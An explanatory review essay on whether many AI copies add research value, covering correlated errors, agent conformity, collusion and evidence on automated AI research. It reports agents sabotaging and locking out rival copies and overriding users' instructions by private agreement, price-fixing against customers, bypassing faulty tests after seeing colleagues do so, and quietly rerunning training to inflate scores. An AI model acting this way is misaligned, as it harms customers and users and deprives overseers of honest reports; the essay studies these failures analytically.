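Averaging more copies reduces the variance from their independent errors, but not from the errors they share. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, even unlimited copies only halve the variance. For example, if one copy is typically wrong by 10 days, the average of 100 copies is typically wrong by 1 day when their errors are unrelated, but by about 7 days when ρ is 0.5.

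Statisticians often turn this into an effective number, meaning the number of independent estimates that would be equally accurate:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Correlation (ρ) | 10 copies | 100 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

This limit is stricter than the power law in Forethought's model, where every tenfold increase in researchers still helps. But it applies only when the copies answer the same question. If a thousand copies each repair a different program, their similarity does no harm unless they all introduce the same fault.

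Copies' errors are correlated because all the copies draw their tokens from the same probabilities, even though each draws separately. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 95%, nearly every copy will choose it, and asking more copies only makes the mistake look better supported.

### How correlated the errors are

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested markets in which copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet against each other on questions with one true and one false answer. The correlation between the copies' errors was about 0.70, which made ten copies equivalent to 1.4 forecasters with independent errors. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right 66 to 70% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy. The questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which may have raised the correlation.

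Much of the correlation seems to come from a late stage of training in which developers teach a model to prefer the answers that raters like. In a model with 70 billion weights, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so developers would probably not want to skip it.

Different models share many mistakes too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes, and their majority vote did no better than the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent.

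Some of those errors are debatable, because the answer counted as right was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But even where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on this and two similar tests. The correlations behind these estimates imply that an unlimited number of people would be worth roughly 6 to 12 votes, and an unlimited number of such models about 3 at most. The human figures are rougher, because they treat all the people as interchangeable.

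When somebody can check the answers, how often all the models fail at once matters more. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong. That is 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. Even a perfect judge of which model to trust could therefore have scored only 94.8%. Seventeen problems are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the result shows that a large and varied group of models can still share weaknesses.

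Improving models may not make their mistakes less alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree with each other more often when both are wrong. This may be partly because the questions that good models still get wrong are ambiguous or have tempting wrong answers. The type of work also matters much. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), the correlation between three companies' models ranged from −0.45 on a molecule-design task to 0.50 on finding a short route between 100 points. A correlation measured on quiz questions is therefore a poor guide to how copies would do in research.

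### Agents that follow each other

Copies often make the same choice even when they have a huge number of options. In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the program the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked a swarm to make something impressive and let each agent choose its own project. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures although they could have warned each other.

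A habit that is harmless in one agent can be a serious problem when hundreds have it. Anthropic had agents share a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. Each agent repeatedly asked the system to take its jobs, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, since they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

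Agents can also become more alike by watching one another. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, a study that *Science Advances* published in 2026, gave groups of up to 1,000 agents two meaningless options. Each agent started with one at random. The experimenters then picked one agent at a time, showed it everybody else's current choice and asked it to choose again, without telling it to agree with anyone. The chance that it picked the first option was close to

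½ × (1 + tanh(β × m))

where m is that option's lead as a share of the group, and β, the "majority force", depends on the model and the size of the group. Suppose 60 agents out of 100 favour the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent picks that option with a probability of 60%, which only preserves the split. If β is 3.75, the probability is 82%, and the majority soon takes over.

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports that Llama 3 70B agents could reach full agreement in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80, and GPT-4 Turbo agents in groups of up to about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached full agreement in a group of 1,000, the largest size tested. These models are now old, but the more capable ones tended to agree in larger groups.

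*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) offers the simple explanation that weaker models can't detect a slight majority in a long list. That isn't settled, because De Marzo and colleagues found that models differed little at plain counting. The options also had no right answer and no consequences, so the study measured conformity and provides little evidence about useful cooperation.

Discussion has a similar effect on questions that have a right answer. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), 30 copies of a small Qwen model solved arithmetic problems and then revised their answers. Copies that revised alone ended up with the equivalent of about six different answers, while copies that read each other's answers ended up with 1.8. The copies that read each other's answers switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. But the copies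 that revised alone improved about as much, so the gain seems to have come from reconsidering the problem rather than from discussion.

### Facts that only one agent knows

Agreement is most harmful when somebody in the group has a good reason to disagree. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested this with 65 problems. In one, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels stocked with supplies and that a mudslide has blocked the trails to North Hill. One agent alone knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to West City, and another alone knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. North Hill is the right choice, but the agents can work this out only by combining what they know.

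Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for one agent that had all the facts. The agents could use a fact once another agent mentioned it, but they seldom asked what the others knew, and larger groups did worse. People have the same trouble to a lesser degree. On three of the problems, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for individuals who had all the facts. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 23.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a single agent that had all the facts.

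At least one newer model does much better. In Anthropic's version of the test, described earlier, groups of Mythos 5 agents were correct about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models were correct at most 36% of the time.

Unlike people, four copies with a page of facts each could also skip the discussion and put all four pages in one copy's context, which should bring them close to the single agent's score. This stops working when the team is too large for all its facts to fit, because someone then has to decide what to leave out.

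### Making copies less alike

Begin and colleagues compared several ways to lower the correlation. Raising the temperature, which evens out the model's probabilities, from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 it fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 70% to 62%. Giving the ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or specialist, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Using two different models lowered it to 0.40. Apart from the highest temperature, which reduced accuracy too much, no method made ten agents worth more than a little over two independent ones.

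The change in the prompt has to be substantial. When Kohli reworded the question or reversed the order of the possible answers, the nine models were still worth 2.2 votes, and asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that agents with different personas overlapped less and performed better than agents that shared one. On programming problems, *DIANOIA* (2026) even reports a slightly negative correlation, about −0.15, between agents prompted to be a minimalist, a sceptic and an explorer. This is surprising because some problems are usually hard for all agents, and the experiment would be worth repeating on harder tasks.

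Using a mix of models is awkward for a firm like Patel's. Models trained from different starting points are hard to merge, and they need a translator to exchange their internal numbers. The firm also has to develop each one separately, so it loses some of the advantage of copying.

It may also do less than expected to catch mistakes. Suppose one model checks another's work, and each wrongly accepts a share p of false claims. The share that both accept is

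p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but halving each model's error rate instead reduces it to 4.2%. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found much the same in tests of 15 models. They read each model's judgement from its internal activations, and pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the activations another way. A more accurate checker therefore usually helps more than an unrelated one.

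Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models label both claims as true, they must have made the same mistake. The method misses cases where both models confidently label the false claim as true and the true claim as false, which are probably the errors a company should worry about most.

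### Three copies with conflicting orders

*What fully automated firms will look like* states that in a company of copies "there is no principal-agent problem", because every employee would work only for the company's profit.

Anthropic tested this fairly directly by giving three copies of the same model access to one program and telling each to rewrite it in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about one another. Each group of three had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 groups for each model it tested.

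Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own, sometimes disguising what they were doing. In many runs, one copy ended the dispute by locking the others out. Most groups of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with a lockout or never settled. Groups of Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, though sometimes only after one copy had locked the others out and then relented. In many of the truces, the copies apologised, removed the harmful code and asked a person to decide.

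Some Mythos 5 groups instead agreed to a contest that the fastest version of the program would win. In one group, the copy assigned the language Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. Rust won, and the other two copies gave up the tasks their users had set them. The result was peaceful and perhaps sensible, but no user had approved it. Two of the three copies had put an agreement with the other copies above their instructions, which is a new kind of principal-agent problem.

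Large organisations constantly give contradictory orders, for example when the sales department wants a product released and the safety department wants it delayed. Patel could reply that a well-run firm wouldn't do this to its copies. A central model that read every instruction might catch the worst conflicts, but it would have to detect them before the copies did.

### Copies that cooperate against somebody else

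Copies can also cooperate too well. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, bought at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. Buyers would have paid more whether or not the agents could communicate. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those with no way to talk matched each other's publicly listed prices to the penny.

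Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran a similar game with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, which could not talk to each other. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" ones to think only of the present:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
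| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents, with 32 and 14 billion weights | 21% |

Collusion here depended on the agents having similar instructions and information, and it mostly disappeared with five sellers. Using models of different sizes had almost no effect on collusion, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Keppo and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion, so a clear rule can help.

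In both pricing games, the agents served their employers well at the expense of customers. In an automated firm, cooperation between copies could instead come at the expense of the owners. For example, if one copy manages a budget and another audits it, both may find it easier to accept each other's reports than to start a dispute. Neither game tested this, but it could happen without any copy intending harm.

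### Why equal weights don't give equal aims

A model's behaviour depends on both its weights and its context. Training may give every copy the same general disposition, such as completing the task its user sets, but that disposition leads each copy to serve its own user. Two copies that negotiate for a buyer and a seller will therefore pursue opposing goals. In the pricing game, a single line about how far ahead to plan was enough to cut the markup over the competitive price from 22% to nearly zero.

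Context can also change how an agent behaves once it has started work. Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026) describes experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, in which programming agents encountered a faulty test. They were told not to bypass it but were allowed to report it. In one experiment, 94% of agents broke the rule after seeing a colleague's shortcut accepted, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, a planted violation helped to raise rule-breaking from 11% to 30% over several rounds, though warnings from agents that followed the rules limited the spread.

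A firm could train all its copies to have an aim that no ordinary instruction can override, such as caring about the company as a whole. That would reduce conflict, but the firm would then depend on getting the aim right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training produces a harmful aim. If a firm trained 1,000 workers entirely separately, about ten would have such an aim, and the other 990 could notice and report them. If it instead used 1,000 copies of one model, there would be a 99% chance that none had a harmful aim and a 1% chance that all of them did, in which case there might be nobody left to object. The average number of harmful workers is ten in both cases.

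Merging and distillation make this worse, because either can spread a backdoor or a bad habit from one copy to the others. Copies may also go wrong together without either process. De Marzo told Öz that groups of well-behaved agents can end up in "collectively misaligned states purely through conformity".

### Whether better training would solve this

The best defence of Patel's essay is that he was writing about future systems, and these faults come from how developers train models today. As Epoch AI pointed out, developers have mostly trained models to work alone, so it's not surprising that copies treat an unexpected colleague as an obstacle. Some of the newest models already do much better. Mythos 5 is one example, and Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials where it had seen a colleague's shortcut accepted. Li and colleagues got much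 better group decisions from several families of models just by giving the agents a simple structure for their discussion.

This defence is more convincing for goals than for mistakes. Developers can train a model to ask who else is working on a program and reward it for settling disputes honestly. But copies with the same weights have the same gaps in their knowledge until they learn different things, and the evidence so far is that more accurate models share more of their errors.

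Progress on goals may not come automatically either. Anthropic writes that nothing in its results suggests these failures are permanent, "but nothing suggests they will fix themselves, either". It found that its more capable models could also lock out their rivals faster. Training for teamwork is risky too, because an agent that is good at guessing what its colleagues want and keeping agreements with them is also well equipped to fix prices. Developers would have to teach copies when to refuse an agreement, and test them in cases where the person it would harm isn't there to object.

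## Whether automated research is speeding up AI progress

Even copies with perfectly matched goals could cause a takeoff inside a laboratory only if they could do AI research. In 2026 several groups tested whether agents can do this research, and the leading laboratories published figures on how far they had automated their own work. Agents mostly failed when they had to do a whole project alone. But the most detailed outside study of a laboratory estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025.

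### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a problem that people had recently solved. The models had to invent a new technique for the later stages of training and beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) for experiments and no internet access.

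Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the method. Even that part seems to have come from techniques Sol already had access to. In the full report of the same name, Owen (2026) gives a figure of 2% for Fable 5, which the summary treats as no improvement.

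Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

This makes it harder to use many copies. Suppose one attempt in 200 would find something as good as SDPO. At least one of a thousand attempts would then almost certainly succeed, and 100,000 processors could run them all in 30 hours. But the laboratory would have to find the real success among hundreds of inflated reports. It could rerun the most promising methods itself, so this adds work but doesn't rule out the approach. Nobody knows whether the true success rate is one in 200 or practically zero.

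Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying one out.

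The test covers only one successful invention. Most human attempts at a new training method produce nothing as good as SDPO, so an ordinary researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably have failed too. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a broader task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resembles its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and web access. The papers' authors then graded its work as they would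 a conference submission.

The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the agents handled the engineering well, reviewing the literature, fixing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments by themselves. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' first ideas also resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days documenting a negative result. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

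More copies would probably not have fixed this. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, and they rarely started helpers with an empty context to try something new. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that coordinates several agents. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes. The AI reviewers are a more hopeful sign, because a reliable judge could help to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment didn't test whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

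Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They couldn't test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The same limits may have lowered its score on Epoch AI's test.

Newer models still fall short in ordinary work too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

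Agents do much better when a computer can score every attempt. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at making a small language model train faster. They say they don't know how much of frontier AI development can be scored this way. If most of it can, agents' failures on open-ended projects matter much less for a takeoff.

### What the laboratories report

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work by mid-August. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the humans.

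People still direct much of the work. They intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI's November follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, still describes the agents' performance as uneven.

Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software (Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The effect on research speed depends on how much of a researcher's time goes to programming. If programming took 40% of that time and AI did 80% of that programming instantly, the researcher would work about 1.5 times as fast, rather than five times.

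Anthropic has also surveyed its staff about how much its models help them. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged the survey weak evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to judge how much the models help them. But METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. In a later review, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

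Google DeepMind seems more cautious. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's two thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch estimates about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of them by late 2027.

### 124 times the tokens, 1.6 times the experiments

According to Naam's summary of OpenAI's figures, token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Neither number appears in the text of OpenAI's document, so they presumably come from its charts. OpenAI does report in the text that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. It adds that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, so the agents may not account for the whole increase.

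At face value, the two figures imply that ten times as many tokens bring only 25% more experiments, an exponent of about 0.1. This probably underestimates what extra copies add, because the starting point was so low. A researcher who spent $5 a day on agents in January and $620 in August would also show a 124-fold increase.

Working time gives a fairer comparison. If agents did almost nothing at the start, adding 3.1 days of their work to each human day multiplied total working time by 4.1. If that increase produced 1.6 times as many experiments, the exponent relating experiments to working time is about 0.33, close to Forethought's median of 0.3 for extra researchers who share a fixed supply of computing power. The match is partly luck, because an agent's hour isn't worth the same as a researcher's and OpenAI's computing power wasn't fixed.

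The number of experiments also doesn't measure their quality. Agents might help researchers choose better experiments, or lead them to run more pointless ones. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its activity figures, because the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

### Why the same pace takes more research

A laboratory can do far more research each year without improving its models any faster, because it finds the easiest improvements first. In Forethought's growth model, with its median values, a laboratory needs 2^(0.25/0.3), or about 1.8, times as many researchers to keep the same pace after each doubling of software quality. If quality doubled twice a year, the number of researchers would have to grow about 3.2-fold every year. If the human staff stayed the same size, progress would speed up only if agents provided more than that growth.

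Smith describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each further unit of progress cost more. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam cites Anthropic's statement that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the company's current pace.

Naam treats this as a reason for doubt, but it also means that AI could be contributing a lot even when the rate of progress is steady. If the rate would have halved without AI agents, then by keeping it steady they made it twice what it would otherwise have been.

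### How strong the feedback loop is

Naam estimates that the loop from better AI to faster research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He draws on a model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by roughly 9%. The loop would need 15% per point to sustain itself, so in that model it would have to be only 1.7 times stronger. If Naam measures the loop's strength the same way, his estimate implies a gain of 1.5 to 3% per point.

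Several assumptions lower Naam's figure. He takes OpenAI's data as a sign that most extra AI activity doesn't become useful research, and he expects returns from more training and thinking time to keep diminishing steeply. He also points out that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than expected from coding benchmarks. He calls the calibration tentative and wants it updated as better data arrive.

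The argument is weakest when extended into the future. As long as people must steer the agents, a better model adds little if those people are already busy. Once a model no longer needs steering, its copies can multiply without waiting for human attention, and the feedback could strengthen quite suddenly. Naam correctly replies that even fully autonomous researchers would face diminishing returns, but the growth model already accounts for these and still permits an explosion at some plausible parameter values.

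Patel makes the best-known recent case for the other side in an essay that Smith quotes. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved very fast because they could practise on problems with checkable answers. He thinks much of the progress in both fields comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring areas. In 2025, he was much more doubtful about automated research. In a November 2026 discussion, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says he expects superintelligence by 2030, though he still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

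Epoch AI's test complicates this comparison, because the models did badly even though a computer could score their training methods. Each score required an expensive and noisy training run, whereas a proof checker gives a definite answer almost at once. But models were also poor at mathematics three years ago, so one bad result from models that are already out of date can't rule out a similar improvement.

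### Whether progress has accelerated

In September, Naam saw no sign of acceleration in the data. METR published its study of Anthropic in early November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

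The result depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. With the lower estimate of 1.4 for the current pace, AI made progress 1.3 times as fast.

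Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, so it had an interest in appearing to improve quickly. But METR took no payment and was free to publish its main conclusions.

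Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from the study that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, could be less than a year away, though he calls this a naive extrapolation. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but a doubled pace doesn't show that the self-improvement loop can sustain itself.

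Naam and METR could both be right. Suppose AI's help grew enough to make progress 1.6 times as fast while Anthropic's models gained 15 index points. The pace of progress would then have risen by only about 3% per point, at the top of the range that Naam's estimate implies. If the models gained just five points, the rise would be 10% per point, close to the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. Both percentages could understate the gain in research productivity, which may have risen more than the pace did because extra effort brings diminishing returns.

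Other signs point to fast progress. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) checked ten predictions in August and found that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50% sooner than expected. But the milestones were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI to reach. The METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warns that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

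### How much of the speed-up comes from copies

Most of these measurements concern the ability of one copy. The capability index scores individual models, and METR estimates the length of task each model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that these task lengths rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. The projects that Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues set also tested one agent, even where it could call on helpers. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger comparison of this type, with 153 runs by 18 models trying to speed up a small model's training.

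OpenAI's figures on tokens and working time come closest to measuring the number of copies, but its models also improved over the same months. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic also combines the two effects, since Anthropic's researchers had better models and could run more of them. OpenAI's average of 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. At that rate, a research organisation of a thousand people would have about a thousand agents at work on average, far fewer than the millions in forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

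OpenAI could learn more from differences among its own researchers. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) attributes the gap to a few people who are comfortable managing many agents. If those people made discoveries much faster with the same models, that would be some evidence that running more copies speeds up research. But the best researchers may also be the ones who use agents most, so a fair test would assign agent budgets at random and compare what each group contributed to the next model.
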